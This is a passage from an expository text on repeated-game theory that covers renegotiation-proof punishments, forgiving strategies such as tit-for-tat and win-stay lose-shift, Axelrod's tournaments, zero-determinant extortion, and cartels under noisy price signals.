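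A player who defects gains 1 now, by getting 3 instead of 2, and loses 3 in the next round, by getting -1 instead of 2. Cooperating is at least as good when

3δ ≥ 1, that is, when δ ≥ 1/3.

The defector must also be willing to do penance. Refusing gains 1 in the current round, because the defector gets 0 instead of -1. But it postpones the penance to the next round, which loses 3 because the defector then gets -1 instead of 2. The defector is therefore willing to do penance only if 3δ ≥ 1, which again means δ ≥ 1/3.

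The punisher gets 3 during the penance and would get only 2 by cooperating. At δ = 0.9, the average payoff from the start of the penance is 1.7 for the defector and 2.1 for the punisher. Cancelling the penance would give each of them 2, so the defector would like to cancel it but the punisher would not agree. The equilibrium is also strongly renegotiation-proof, because every continuation payoff lies on the edge of the feasible set between (2, 2) and (-1, 3), where no feasible alternative is better for both players.

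Grim trigger has the same threshold of 1/3. The penance gives the defector an average payoff of 3δ - 1, which equals the minmax payoff of 0 when δ is 1/3. One round of penance is then as severe as permanent defection. When δ is higher, the penance is milder but still deters defection.

Joseph Farrell conjectured in 1983 that only repeated one-shot play would survive renegotiation in the prisoner's dilemma. Van Damme disproved this in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1986; a version was published in 1989) by showing that patient players can sustain any feasible and individually rational outcome with punishments that benefit the punisher. Farrell and Maskin accepted the correction in a reply, *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989), and noted that mutual cooperation can be sustained for exactly the same values of the discount factor δ with renegotiation as without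 it.

When players are patient, the strong definition leaves only efficient outcomes in the donation game, such as equal cooperation at (2, 2) or the unequal arrangement that pays 2.6 and 0.2. It rules out constant defection and outcomes in which both players cooperate only part of the time.

### A condition for two players

Farrell and Maskin generalise from this example. Suppose two players want to sustain payoffs v₁ and v₂, both above their minmax payoffs. For each player i there must be a pair of actions to use as i's punishment, with two properties:

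- player i gets less than vᵢ even by responding to the punisher as well as possible;
- the punisher gets at least as much as in normal play.

If both punishments exist, the payoffs are weakly renegotiation-proof for all δ close enough to 1. In the donation game, player 1's punishment is to cooperate while player 2 defects. Player 1 could get at most 0 by resisting, and player 2 gets 3, more than they would get under any individually rational arrangement. The same punishments therefore work for every target.

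The punishment lasts a fixed number of rounds and restarts if player i resists, as in Fudenberg and Maskin's folk theorem. During the punishment, player i's continuation payoff rises towards vᵢ, while the punisher's either falls towards its normal level or stays there. No stage is better for both players than another, so they never both want to skip ahead. Guenther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on Renegotiation in repeated games*, corrected a faulty step in the original proof, but the condition remains valid.

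The condition is also nearly necessary. If player 2 also did worse in player 1's worst continuation than in normal play, both would want to return to normal play at once, so player 2 must do at least as well while punishing. The necessary condition differs from the sufficient one only in allowing player 1's best response to yield exactly v₁.

### Games in which fewer outcomes survive

In many games, nobody can punish a deviator without also losing something. Farrell and Maskin's starkest example is a version of stone-scissors-paper in which the winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and both get 0 in a tie. In the one-shot equilibrium, each player chooses at random and gets 1/3 on average. Two patient players could get about 1/2 each by taking turns to win. If they threaten to return to random play after any deviation, taking turns is a subgame-perfect equilibrium when δ is at least about 0.82.

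None of these gains can be sustained if the players can renegotiate. Suppose player 2 is punishing player 1, and let m be the probability of the action player 2 is most likely to choose. Player 1 can win with probability m by choosing whatever beats that action. Only one of player 2's actions beats any given choice by player 1, so player 2 wins with probability at most m. The punisher therefore never gets more than the target could get by resisting. By the condition above, v₁ must be at least v₂, and reversing the roles shows that v₂ must be at least v₁.

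Every continuation must therefore give the two players equal payoffs. If one continuation gave higher payoffs than another, both players would prefer it, so all continuations must have the same payoffs. A deviation then does not affect future payoffs, so the players can only play the one-shot equilibrium in every round.

The effect on cartels is less drastic. Farrell and Maskin consider two firms that have no costs and choose quantities, with a market price of 2 minus total output. The monopoly profit is 1, and if renegotiation were impossible, patient firms could split it in any proportion that leaves both with something. To punish firm 1, firm 2 produces a large quantity q while firm 1 produces nothing. Firm 2 then earns q(2 - q), and firm 1 could earn (2 - q)²/4 by producing its most profitable quantity instead. Raising q above 1 makes the punishment harsher by reducing what firm 1 could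 earn, but it also lowers firm 2's profit.

Suppose firm 1's share of the monopoly profit is 1/9. Then q must be at least 4/3 to stop firm 1 from gaining by resisting. At q = 4/3, firm 2 earns 8/9, the same as its own share. If firm 1's share were any smaller, firm 2 would lose money by punishing and would agree to stop. Each firm must therefore get more than 1/9 of the profit.

When the firms choose prices, each needs about 0.318 of the monopoly profit. A punished firm can slightly undercut any price it can predict and take the whole market, so the punisher has to choose prices at random. For δ close enough to 1, this game has no strongly renegotiation-proof equilibrium.

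These results for random punishments assume that players can observe the probabilities their opponents use. If they see only the actions, later payoffs must vary with the action taken, as in the folk theorem, and both players may then prefer what follows one action to what follows another. Safronov and Strulovici (2018), in *Contestable Norms*, give an example in which this eliminates every efficient weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium and leaves only an inefficient one-shot equilibrium, repeated forever.

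### Which proposals are credible

In a finitely repeated game, renegotiation-proofness has a natural definition. In the last round, the players discard any equilibrium if another is better for both. In the round before, they build equilibria using only the continuations that remain, discard the dominated ones, and so on back to the first round. An infinitely repeated game has no last round, so whether players can credibly propose an agreement today depends on what they could credibly propose tomorrow. Definitions for infinitely repeated games resolve this circularity in different ways.

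Even the finite definition can give strange results. In Ray's example, a lender chooses which of two projects a borrower may invest in. The lender is indifferent between them, but the borrower earns more from one. The lender would therefore lose nothing by imposing the other project after a default, and can threaten to do so.

Suppose the interest rate is 10%, defaulting costs the borrower 110, and the better project returns 22 percentage points more than the worse one. In the last round, the borrower will repay a loan of up to 100. The threat of switching to the worse project after a default raises this limit to 120 in the round before and 144 in the round before that. But if the worse project can absorb only 130, both sides strictly prefer the better project when a loan of 144 is available, even after a default. The threat therefore disappears, and the limit one round earlier is 100 again.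 Over six rounds the loans are 144, 120, 100, 144, 120 and 100, so cooperation breaks down periodically even though nobody has defaulted.

Pearce (1987), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria*, takes a different view of what makes a proposal credible. In his theory, players reject a switch to any agreement that would later give them all a reason to restart it. Suppose that after a defection one player suggests starting grim trigger again. Grim trigger depends on permanent defection after the next offence, but the players will be just as tempted to start again then, so if they forgive this time, they have no reason to believe the threat.

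Grim trigger still fails this test when δ is above 1/3, but now because the players can switch from permanent defection to the penance strategy. That strategy gives both players a higher payoff after every history and never gives both a reason to restart it. More broadly, Pearce differs from Farrell and Maskin by allowing an equilibrium to include a punishment that hurts everyone, provided no credible alternative avoids an outcome that bad. Under Pearce's definition, the efficiency lost to renegotiation disappears as δ approaches 1.

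Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1993), in *Renegotiation and Symmetry in Repeated Games*, add bargaining power to this approach. They study symmetric games and assume that all players have equal power. A player can object to a low continuation payoff if some other self-enforcing agreement would never, after any history, give anyone so little. For example, a penance of five rounds in the donation game at δ = 0.9 satisfies both of Farrell and Maskin's definitions but leaves the defector with an average payoff of about 0.77. The defector could object that a one-round penance is enough for deterrence and never leaves anyone with less than 1.7.

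Under modest assumptions, the equilibria that survive such objections treat all players alike after every history, even when only one has cheated. Farrell and Maskin's theory favours punishments that spare the punisher, so the two theories can imply very different responses to the same defection.

### Whether players can punish a proposal

All these definitions compare equilibria without modelling the negotiation. They differ over how much players trust each other after a defection. Matthew Rabin, in *Reneging and Renegotiation*, assumes that players distrust the promises of someone who has cheated, so an offer to start afresh may fail even if both would gain from it. This assumption allows more cooperation than Farrell and Maskin's theory in some games, but in others it rules out efficient equilibria however patient the players are.

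Safronov and Strulovici go further and let players respond strategically to a proposal to renegotiate. In their example, two coworkers, Ann and Bob, are in an arrangement that pays them 0.5 each, and Ann proposes one that would pay 1 each. If Bob accepts, they adopt it. If he refuses, they move to an equilibrium that pays him 2 and Ann 0. Bob would therefore refuse, and Ann, who foresees this, never makes the proposal. The bad arrangement persists even though the players can talk freely and would honour any agreement they reached.

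This works only if some outcomes favour one player at the other's expense. Safronov and Strulovici find that when players are patient and can make proposals very often, an arrangement can last if each player gets more than they would in the individually rational outcome that is best for the other. In the donation game, the outcome that is best for one player gives the other 0, so arrangements that give both players barely more than 0 can last. In a game where both players want the same outcome, only that outcome lasts. Letting such players pay each other can lead to worse outcomes, because they can then fine anyone who proposes a change.

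The result depends on letting a failed negotiation affect later play. If players instead continue in the same way after a failed negotiation, regardless of who proposed what, Ann risks nothing by asking. Safronov and Strulovici note that outcomes are efficient under this assumption when players can also make unlimited payments to each other.

A later model by the same two economists, which Safronov (2025) describes in *Strategic Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, assumes that players return to efficient cooperation whenever they can negotiate, and that they can do so as often as deterrence allows. In some two-player games this leaves essentially one outcome, in which each player's payoff is proportional to what that player could gain by deviating. If cooperation means contributing to a shared project, a player whose costs fall has less to gain by withholding the contribution, and so gets a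 smaller payoff. Players may therefore avoid becoming more productive. This effect does not arise in the prisoner's dilemma, where players don't need inefficient punishments.

With three or more players, some of them might renegotiate without the others, and Farrell and Maskin doubted that their definitions of renegotiation-proofness were adequate for this. But larger groups can make punishment easier, because many partners can punish someone who cheated only one of them. In *Renegotiation-Proof Multilateral Enforcement*, Ali, Miller and Yang (2017) find that when everyone sees what happens, renegotiation-proofness does not weaken this kind of enforcement.

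In *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, Cooper and Kuehn (2014) report an experiment on whether talking undermines threats. Participants could exchange messages in a game where they could collude if they expected cheating to be punished. Credible threats made before play were the most effective messages. Giving participants the chance to renegotiate increased collusion, although some of the theory predicts a decrease.

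## Tit-for-tat and forgiving strategies when players make mistakes

So far, players have defected only on purpose, but a player who means to cooperate can also fail by accident, for example when a delivery goes missing. Suppose each intended action has a small chance of turning into its opposite. Both players see what happened, but neither can tell whether the other meant it. Players who intend to cooperate will then sometimes punish each other, so a good punishment must deter defection while reducing the players' payoffs as little as possible.

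### Four rules that use only the last round

Much of the research on this problem concerns memory-one strategies, which depend only on the previous round. Four probabilities of cooperating describe each one.

| Probability of cooperating after: | Both cooperated | Only the other defected | Only this player defected | Both defected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
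| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | x | 1 | x |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A tit-for-tat player starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last action. The generous version forgives each defection with probability x. A win-stay lose-shift player repeats its last action after a payoff of 3 or 2 and switches after a payoff of 0 or -1, so it cooperates exactly when both players chose the same action in the last round.

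Suppose both players use the same strategy and player 1 defects by mistake in round 1. The table gives player 1's action first (C for cooperate, D for defect) and includes the one-round penance that survives renegotiation.

| Round | Grim trigger | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay lose-shift | Penance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | D, C | D, C | D, C | D, C |
| 2 | D, D | C, D | D, D | C, D |
| 3 | D, D | D, C | C, C | C, C |
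| 4 | D, D | C, D | C, C | C, C |

Under grim trigger, one mistake ends cooperation for good. After a mistake, two tit-for-tat players take turns retaliating until one of them makes another mistake. Generous tit-for-tat players do the same until one of them forgives. Win-stay lose-shift restores cooperation after one round of mutual defection. Penance restores it just as fast but needs a longer memory, because a round in which only player 2 defected could be either a proper punishment or a new offence.

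Tit-for-tat does badly even when mistakes are very rare. A mistake moves two tit-for-tat players from mutual cooperation to alternating defections. The next mistake is equally likely to take them back to cooperation or on to mutual defection, and from mutual defection another mistake returns them to alternation. In the long run they spend a quarter of their time cooperating, half alternating and a quarter defecting. Rarer mistakes make each phase last longer but don't change these shares. The average payoffs in the three phases are 2, 1 and 0 per round, so each player averages 1 overall, compared with 2 under constant cooperation.

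Forgiving some defections recovers most of the payoff lost to mistakes. If each action goes wrong 1% of the time, players who forgive one defection in ten average about 1.83 per round, and those who forgive two in three average 1.97. Win-stay lose-shift yields 1.94. Under grim trigger, cooperation lasts about 50 rounds on average and never returns.

### How patient the players must be

Tit-for-tat deters defection when δ is at least 1/3, but its punishments are almost never credible. Suppose mistakes are negligibly rare and the other player has just defected once. Retaliating gives payoffs of 3, -1, 3, -1 and so on, while forgiving gives 2 in every round. A player deciding whether to defect first chooses between the same two streams. Deterrence requires steady cooperation to be worth at least as much as the alternating payoffs, and credible retaliation requires it to be worth no more. Both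 conditions hold only at δ = 1/3. Kalai, Samet and Stanford, in *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma*, found this sensitivity to the discount factor in all nontrivial equilibria of this reactive kind, and concluded that it appears to rule them out as reasonable solutions.

Against a generous tit-for-tat player, cooperating costs 1 now and raises the chance that the other cooperates next round by 1 - x, which is worth 3δ(1 - x). Defecting therefore doesn't pay as long as

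x ≤ 1 - 1/(3δ).

At δ = 0.9 players can forgive up to 63% of defections, and the limit approaches 2/3 as δ approaches 1. Below the limit, players strictly prefer to cooperate even when they are supposed to punish. At the limit they are indifferent after every history, which makes the punishments credible. (This kind of indifference is also useful when each player sees a different signal.)

Win-stay lose-shift requires more patient players. A defector gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round, when both players defect, so δ must be at least 1/2. The strategy's punishments are credible because a player who refuses to join the round of mutual defection loses 1 and delays the return to cooperation. Mistakes make future cooperation less valuable, which raises the threshold for δ to about 0.52 when 1% of actions go wrong and 0.89 when 12.5% do.

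The strategy also works only if the benefit of cooperation is at least twice its cost. Otherwise, a round of mutual defection is too mild a punishment, however patient the players are.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Tit-for-tat became famous by winning two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Every program played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. In each round, both players scored 3 if they cooperated and 1 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 5 and the cooperator 0. The first tournament had 14 entries and matches of a fixed length. The second had 63 programs and five match lengths, from 63 to 308 rounds, which entrants didn't know in advance. Axelrod credited tit-for-tat's success to never defecting first, retaliating, forgiving, not trying to outscore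 the opponent, and being simple.

The programs from the second tournament survive, and in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) reran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the reruns and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31%, so Axelrod's single run could easily have had a different winner. Borufsen's program mostly plays tit-for-tat, but it can break out of mutual defection and alternating retaliation, and it switches to defecting against opponents that seem random or very uncooperative.

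The mix of entries also suited tit-for-tat, because entrants knew how the first tournament had ended and many wrote programs that would cooperate with something like it. Players cooperated in 75% of all moves. When Knight and colleagues introduced errors into 1% of actions, cooperation fell to 65% and Borufsen's program, now in tenth place, finished ahead of tit-for-tat. In an error-free tournament of 272 strategies, programs trained by machine learning took most of the top places. The best of Axelrod's original entries was again Borufsen's, in sixteenth place.

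Axelrod's advice to retaliate and forgive holds up better than his advice to be simple and not envious. The strongest programs in the large tournament were complicated, and they exploited weak opponents while cooperating with one another. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) compared 195 strategies across thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in every setting.

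### Which strategies evolution favours

A tournament has a fixed list of entrants, but in evolutionary models, strategies that earn more become more common, so the mix of opponents changes. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, no other strategy can spread.

*No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Boyd and Lorberbaum, 1987) showed that without mistakes, no strategy that avoids randomising can resist every mixture of newcomers when the future matters enough. For example, some newcomers to a population of tit-for-tat players might play tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row. Everyone cooperates, so the newcomers earn the same as the others. Suppose a few players then join who defect in the first round and play tit-for-tat afterwards. Tit-for-tat players get stuck in alternating retaliation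 with them and average 0.89 against them at δ = 0.9. Tit-for-two-tats players overlook the first defection and average 1.7, so tit-for-two-tats spreads.

This argument depends on two strategies that differ only in situations that never arise, but mistakes make every situation arise sooner or later. Boyd showed in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) that a strategy can then be stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible history.

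Mistakes can also destabilise uncooperative strategies. Maskin (2009), in *Evolution, Cooperation, and Repeated Games*, uses the same payoffs as the donation game here to explain a result he and Drew Fudenberg published in 1990. Suppose everyone cooperates in odd rounds and defects in even rounds, and defects forever if anyone breaks the pattern. Players average a payoff of 1 per round, and without mistakes no single kind of newcomer can do better.

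If players can make mistakes, a mistake will eventually break the pattern of mutual defection. A newcomer can defect like everyone else until that happens, then cooperate once in the next round. If the partner also cooperates in that round, both cooperate from then on; otherwise the newcomer goes back to defecting. Two newcomers who meet get nearly 2 per round, while the original players get 0, so the newcomers spread.

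Fudenberg and Maskin used this argument to show that when mistakes are rare and players are very patient, every evolutionarily stable strategy in the prisoner's dilemma must be almost fully cooperative. They also showed that such strategies exist, including win-stay lose-shift. In games where players disagree about which efficient outcome is best, each player is guaranteed only about as much as they would get in the efficient outcome they like least.

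Newcomers lose 1 whenever a partner doesn't return their signal, so the result depends heavily on patience. In the example, their gain exceeds this loss only if they make up more than about 5.6% of the population at δ = 0.9, or more than about 0.5% at δ = 0.99. In Boyd's model, uncooperative strategies can be stable alongside cooperative ones.

In the early 1990s, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund ran influential simulations of how populations move between strategies. When players could react only to the other's last action, defectors usually took over first, then tit-for-tat, and finally generous tit-for-tat. When players could also react to their own last action, win-stay lose-shift did best in the long run. It is bad at establishing cooperation, because against a permanent defector it alternates between cooperating and defecting and averages -0.5 per round. But it has an advantage over tit-for-tat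 once cooperation is common. After a mistaken defection against someone who always cooperates, a win-stay lose-shift player keeps defecting and earns 3 per round. This stops unconditional cooperators from spreading, which would leave the population open to defectors.

The success of win-stay lose-shift also depends on the payoffs. According to *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (2012), it can withstand a sizeable share of other strategies if twice the payoff from mutual cooperation exceeds the sum of the payoffs from lone defection and mutual defection. The donation game meets this condition, since 4 exceeds 3, but Axelrod's payoffs do not, because both sides equal 6.

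More recent work confirms that it matters whether players remember their own actions. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) finds that when players follow fixed rules based only on the other player's last action, any errors stop repetition from favouring cooperation. If the rules can also use a player's own last action, repetition still favours cooperation at low error rates.

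Many earlier simulations found that cooperation evolved only when cooperators gave up little relative to the benefit they provided. Nowak attributes this partly to small populations and low mutation rates, meaning that players rarely switched to a random strategy. In populations of 1,000 with a mutation rate of 1%, memory-one strategies reached or very nearly reached the highest possible average payoff in all the prisoner's dilemmas he tested. In donation games, where the highest average payoff requires full cooperation, this could happen even when the donor gave up 95% of what the recipient gained. Populations of 100 often failed to come close to the highest payoff.

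Cooperation usually breaks down when players gradually become too lenient. Frequent mutation in a large population slows this drift by maintaining a variety of strategies. It also helps a defecting population return to cooperation, because tit-for-tat-like strategies appear sooner. But too much mutation overwhelms selection, and cooperation declines again.

### Extortion and its limits

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered that some memory-one strategies let one player control the relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs. Call the payoffs s₁ and s₂. Player 1 can choose cooperation probabilities that guarantee

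αs₁ + βs₂ + γ = 0

for certain constants α, β and γ, whatever player 2 does. The name zero-determinant strategies comes from the proof, in which player 1's choice makes the determinant of a matrix equal to zero.

For example, player 1 can fix player 2's average payoff at 1 by cooperating with probability 2/3 after player 2 cooperates and 1/3 after player 2 defects. Each time player 2 cooperates, player 2's payoff falls by 1 in that round and rises by an average of 3 × 1/3 = 1 in the next, so player 2 gets the same average payoff from any strategy. Generous tit-for-tat with x = 2/3 likewise fixes the other player's average payoff at 2.

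Player 1 can also use such a strategy for extortion. Suppose player 1 cooperates 60% of the time after player 2 cooperates and never after player 2 defects. If player 2 cooperates in a fraction y of the rounds, player 1's average payoff is 2.4y and player 2's is 0.8y. Player 1 always gets three times as much as player 2, yet player 2's best response is to cooperate all the time. Tit-for-tat is the fair version, in which both players get the same average payoff.

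Press and Dyson found in simulations that opponents who adjusted their strategies to raise their own payoffs eventually accepted the extortion. A more sophisticated opponent could refuse, taking a lower payoff in the hope of getting better terms, but this only works if the extortioner is willing to change strategy too.

Extortion does much worse in an evolving population, because extortioners also meet each other. If each must get three times as much as the other, both get 0. After a single mistake, two players using the strategy above soon both defect. Someone who always cooperates gets 0.8 against an extortioner, more than extortioners get against each other, so extortion cannot take over the population.

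Extortioners could avoid this by recognising and cooperating with one another. Adami and Hintze argue in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012) that this advantage would not last, because other strategies would evolve to counteract the recognition.

An individual opponent can also make extortion unprofitable. *Outlearning extortioners* (2023) describes unbending strategies, which can lead an extortioner to play more fairly as it tries to earn more. For example, against generous tit-for-tat with x = 1/3, the extortioner above averages 1.33 but would get 2 by switching to tit-for-tat. The opponent must be willing to hold out, since giving in would raise their own payoff from 0.44 to 0.8.

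When Knight and colleagues added a later set of strategies to Axelrod's second tournament, a generous zero-determinant strategy came first. Other strategies of this type were spread throughout the ranking.

### Longer memories

Press and Dyson also proved that a player gains no advantage over a fixed opponent by remembering more rounds than the opponent does. Longer memory can still give both players more ways to sustain cooperation. In *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024), Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues studied very patient players who count the other's defections over the last n rounds of a donation game, where a player who cooperates gives up c so that the other gains b. For cooperation to be an equilibrium, the probability of cooperating must fall by at least c/(nb) for each defection in memory. With a memory of two rounds and b = 3c, players can cooperate with probability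 at most 5/6 after one defection and 2/3 after two.

Tit-for-two-tats is too lenient by this standard because it ignores single defections. An opponent who alternates between defecting and cooperating never triggers punishment and averages 2.5 per round, more than the 2 from steady cooperation.

*Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (2020) reports a supercomputer search of strategies that remember the last three rounds and don't randomise. The search found that a tiny fraction of them both restore cooperation after mistakes and never let an opponent come out ahead.

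### What people do when actions go wrong

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), tested how people handle mistakes. They recruited 384 participants at Harvard to play donation games for real money with anonymous partners over computers. Each game had a 7/8 chance of continuing after every round. In the main treatments, the computer reversed one intended action in eight. Participants knew this and learned of their own errors, but they couldn't tell whether a partner's defection was intentional.

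The table shows behaviour in the last four games of each session. Lenient strategies are those that do not punish a first defection. The researchers estimated the shares of these strategies from participants' choices.

| Benefit ÷ cost | Error rate | Cooperation | Lenient strategies | Always defect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 1/8 | 32% | 18% | 29% |
| 2 | 1/8 | 49% | 62% | 17% |
| 2.5 | 1/8 | 61% | 60% | 14% |
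| 4 | 1/8 | 59% | 63% | 23% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 82% | 82% | 5% |
| 4 | 0 | 78% | 40% | 7% |

At a ratio of 1.5, no cooperative equilibrium existed and people cooperated much less. At ratios of 2 and 2.5, cooperative equilibria existed but required more than one round of memory. People still cooperated at these ratios, so models restricted to memory-one strategies leave out an important part of human behaviour.

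The most common cooperative strategies were lenient versions of tit-for-tat and grim trigger, which punish only after two or three defections. Many participants said they had assumed a first defection was an accident. In their estimates, the researchers found no sign of win-stay lose-shift in the main treatments, even at a ratio of 4, where it was an equilibrium. They had expected people to find it odd to cooperate immediately after mutual defection, as this strategy requires.

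At every ratio of 2 or more, the highest-earning strategy among those participants used was lenient. At a ratio of 4 it was tit-for-two-tats, which is not an equilibrium. A player could have earned 0.2% more by defecting first and then playing tit-for-two-tats, but hardly anyone seems to have tried this. Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the study in 2016, according to FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replications.

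Always defecting was the most profitable strategy when the benefit-to-cost ratio of cooperation was 1.5, but it did badly at 2.5 and 4. Fudenberg and colleagues think participants kept using it because it is the best response for someone who expects everyone else to defect. Some participants almost never tried cooperating, so they had little chance to learn that this belief was wrong.

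## Cooperation when players see only a noisy public signal

The players in the last section sometimes acted by mistake, but each always saw what the other had done. In many relationships, players see only a result, such as a market price or the success of a joint project, which depends on everyone's actions and on chance. A bad result may mean that somebody cheated or that everyone was unlucky.

### Price wars when nobody has cheated

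*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies a cartel whose firms choose how much to produce and see only the market price, which depends on total output and random demand. The firms want to keep output low and the price high. But each could earn more today by producing more than its share, and its rivals could not tell whether the price fell because of the extra output or because of weak demand.

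The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. As long as the market price stays above it, each firm produces its agreed share. When the price falls below it, they all switch to the larger quantities of the one-shot equilibrium for a fixed number of periods and then return to the agreement. A firm that overproduces earns more now but makes this price war more likely. At the agreed quantities, the gain from producing slightly more equals the expected loss from the added risk.

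In equilibrium no firm ever overproduces, and the others know this, so all they learn from a low price is that demand was weak. They start a price war anyway. If they ignored low prices on the grounds that nobody had cheated, overproducing would carry no risk, and every firm would do it. The price war is credible for the same reason as Friedman's punishments, since it is a return to the one-shot equilibrium. (They would all gain by cancelling it together, so the objection about renegotiation applies here too.)

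When players see every action, a severe punishment doesn't reduce their payoffs because they never have to use it. With a noisy signal they do have to use it, which creates a trade-off that Levin (2006) points out in *Repeated Games II*. A lower trigger price means fewer price wars but more temptation to cheat, while longer price wars reduce the temptation but lose more profit. Porter showed separately that the best agreement of this kind usually aims for less than the monopoly profit, because firms that give up some profit in normal periods can make price wars rarer and shorter.

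In Green and Porter's model, price wars are part of how a stable cartel works. Economists had usually taken sudden price falls as evidence that a cartel was breaking down, and some argued that governments had little need to intervene in such markets. Green and Porter suggest the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s as an example. Porter's estimates for it correspond to roughly a 2.5% chance each week of starting a ten-week price war, or about one war a year, with a fifth of all weeks spent in price wars. The model does not fit every cartel. Firms that divide a market by territory, for example, can quickly see who has broken the agreement, so the threat of retaliation is enough to deter cheating.

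### The donation game with a noisy signal

Suppose the players of the donation game no longer see each other's actions. After each round, both see the same signal, either good or bad.

| Actions | Chance of a good signal |
| --- | --- |
| Both cooperate | 0.9 |
| One cooperates, one defects | 0.8 |
| Both defect | 0.1 |

These probabilities come from an example in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). The example only works if players cannot work out each other's actions from their own payoffs. The payoffs of 2, -1, 3 and 0 are therefore averages, and what a player gets in a given round depends only on their own action and the signal. For example, a cooperating player could get 5 after a good signal and lose 25 after a bad one, which averages 2 if the other player cooperates and -1 if the other player defects.

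Under grim trigger, the players now cooperate until the first bad signal and then defect forever. The average payoff v satisfies v = 2(1 - δ) + 0.9δv, because cooperation survives each round with probability 0.9. This gives

v = 2(1 - δ)/(1 - 0.9δ).

Defecting gains a player 1 but lowers the chance that cooperation survives the round to 0.8. It is unprofitable only if δ is at least 10/11 (about 0.91), compared with 1/3 when the players see each other's actions. Greater patience also lowers their average payoff, from 1 at δ = 10/11 to 0.18 at δ = 0.99. Cooperation lasts ten rounds on average regardless of δ, and more patient players give more weight to the endless defection that follows.

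A temporary punishment like Green and Porter's does much better. At δ = 0.99, the players can respond to each bad signal with 11 rounds of mutual defection and then cooperate again, which gives them an average payoff of 0.98. Ten rounds would be too few to deter defection. In the long run, they spend slightly more than half of all rounds punishing each other, even though neither ever cheats.

### Perfect public equilibrium

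Restricting what strategies can depend on makes it easier to find out whether some other strategy would do better still. A strategy is public if it depends only on past signals, not on the player's own past actions. A perfect public equilibrium is a combination of public strategies from which no player can gain by deviating, whatever signals have appeared so far. When players see every action, perfect public equilibrium is the same as subgame-perfect equilibrium. With noisy signals, subgame perfection rules out very little, because it applies only at points where all players know everything that has happened.

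A player loses nothing by using a public strategy if everyone else does, because the others' future play depends only on the signals, which the player also sees. Wolitzky shows that if players don't randomise, restricting them to public strategies does not rule out any outcomes. Players always know which actions their strategies prescribed after earlier signals, so they can use those in place of their actual past actions.

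When players randomise, some outcomes are possible only if they also use their private information. A player can draw different conclusions about the other's action from the same signal, depending on whether they themselves just cooperated or defected, and they may want to act on those conclusions.

The main advantage of perfect public equilibrium is its recursive structure. After any sequence of signals, the rest of play is a perfect public equilibrium of the same repeated game, so the possible continuation payoffs are the same as the possible equilibrium payoffs at the start.

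### From continuation payoffs to current payoffs

*Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1990) presents a method for finding sets of payoffs instead of strategies, which reduces an infinitely repeated game to a series of one-round problems.

Take any set W of payoff combinations, and assign one of them to each signal as the players' continuation payoffs. The current round then becomes a one-shot game in which each player wants to maximise

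(1 - δ) × (today's payoff) + δ × (expected continuation payoff).

A pair of actions is enforceable on W if some assignment of continuation payoffs from W makes it an equilibrium of this one-shot game. W generates the resulting payoffs, and B(W) is the set of all payoffs that W generates. Levin compares the continuation payoffs to rewards that an employer promises to motivate a worker. But in a repeated game no court enforces the promises, so the promised payoffs must themselves be equilibrium payoffs.

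A set of payoffs W is self-generating if it is contained in B(W), the set of payoffs that the players can support with continuation payoffs from W. Every payoff in a bounded self-generating set is the payoff of some perfect public equilibrium.

In the noisy donation game with δ = 10/11, the two payoffs (0, 0) and (1, 1) form such a set:

- For (0, 0), both players defect, and the continuation payoff is 0 after either signal. Cooperating would only cost a player 1.
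- For (1, 1), both players cooperate, and the continuation payoff is 1 after a good signal and 0 after a bad one. Cooperating yields 2/11 + (10/11) × 0.9 = 1, and defecting yields 3/11 + (10/11) × 0.8 = 1, so neither player gains by defecting.

The proof builds the equilibrium one round at a time. It starts with any payoff in W and chooses actions and continuation payoffs that generate it. Each continuation payoff is also in W, so it too has actions and continuation payoffs that generate it. Repeating this step specifies each player's action after every possible sequence of signals. No player can gain by deviating in a single round, so by the one-shot deviation principle no player can gain from any deviation. In the example, this construction produces grim trigger.

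The set must be bounded because otherwise the players could postpone a payoff indefinitely. They could support a payoff of 5 today with a promise of 5/δ tomorrow, support that with a promise of 5/δ² the day after, and so on, without ever receiving anything.

The set E of all perfect public equilibrium payoffs is self-generating, since the continuation payoffs of any such equilibrium are also equilibrium payoffs. It is therefore the largest bounded self-generating set, and B(E) = E.

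To find E, economists start with the set of all feasible payoffs and apply B. This removes any payoff that the players couldn't support even if every feasible payoff were available to them from the next round on. They then apply B to what is left, and so on, and the sets shrink towards E. There is rarely a formula for E, so they usually compute it numerically.

### The best symmetric payoff

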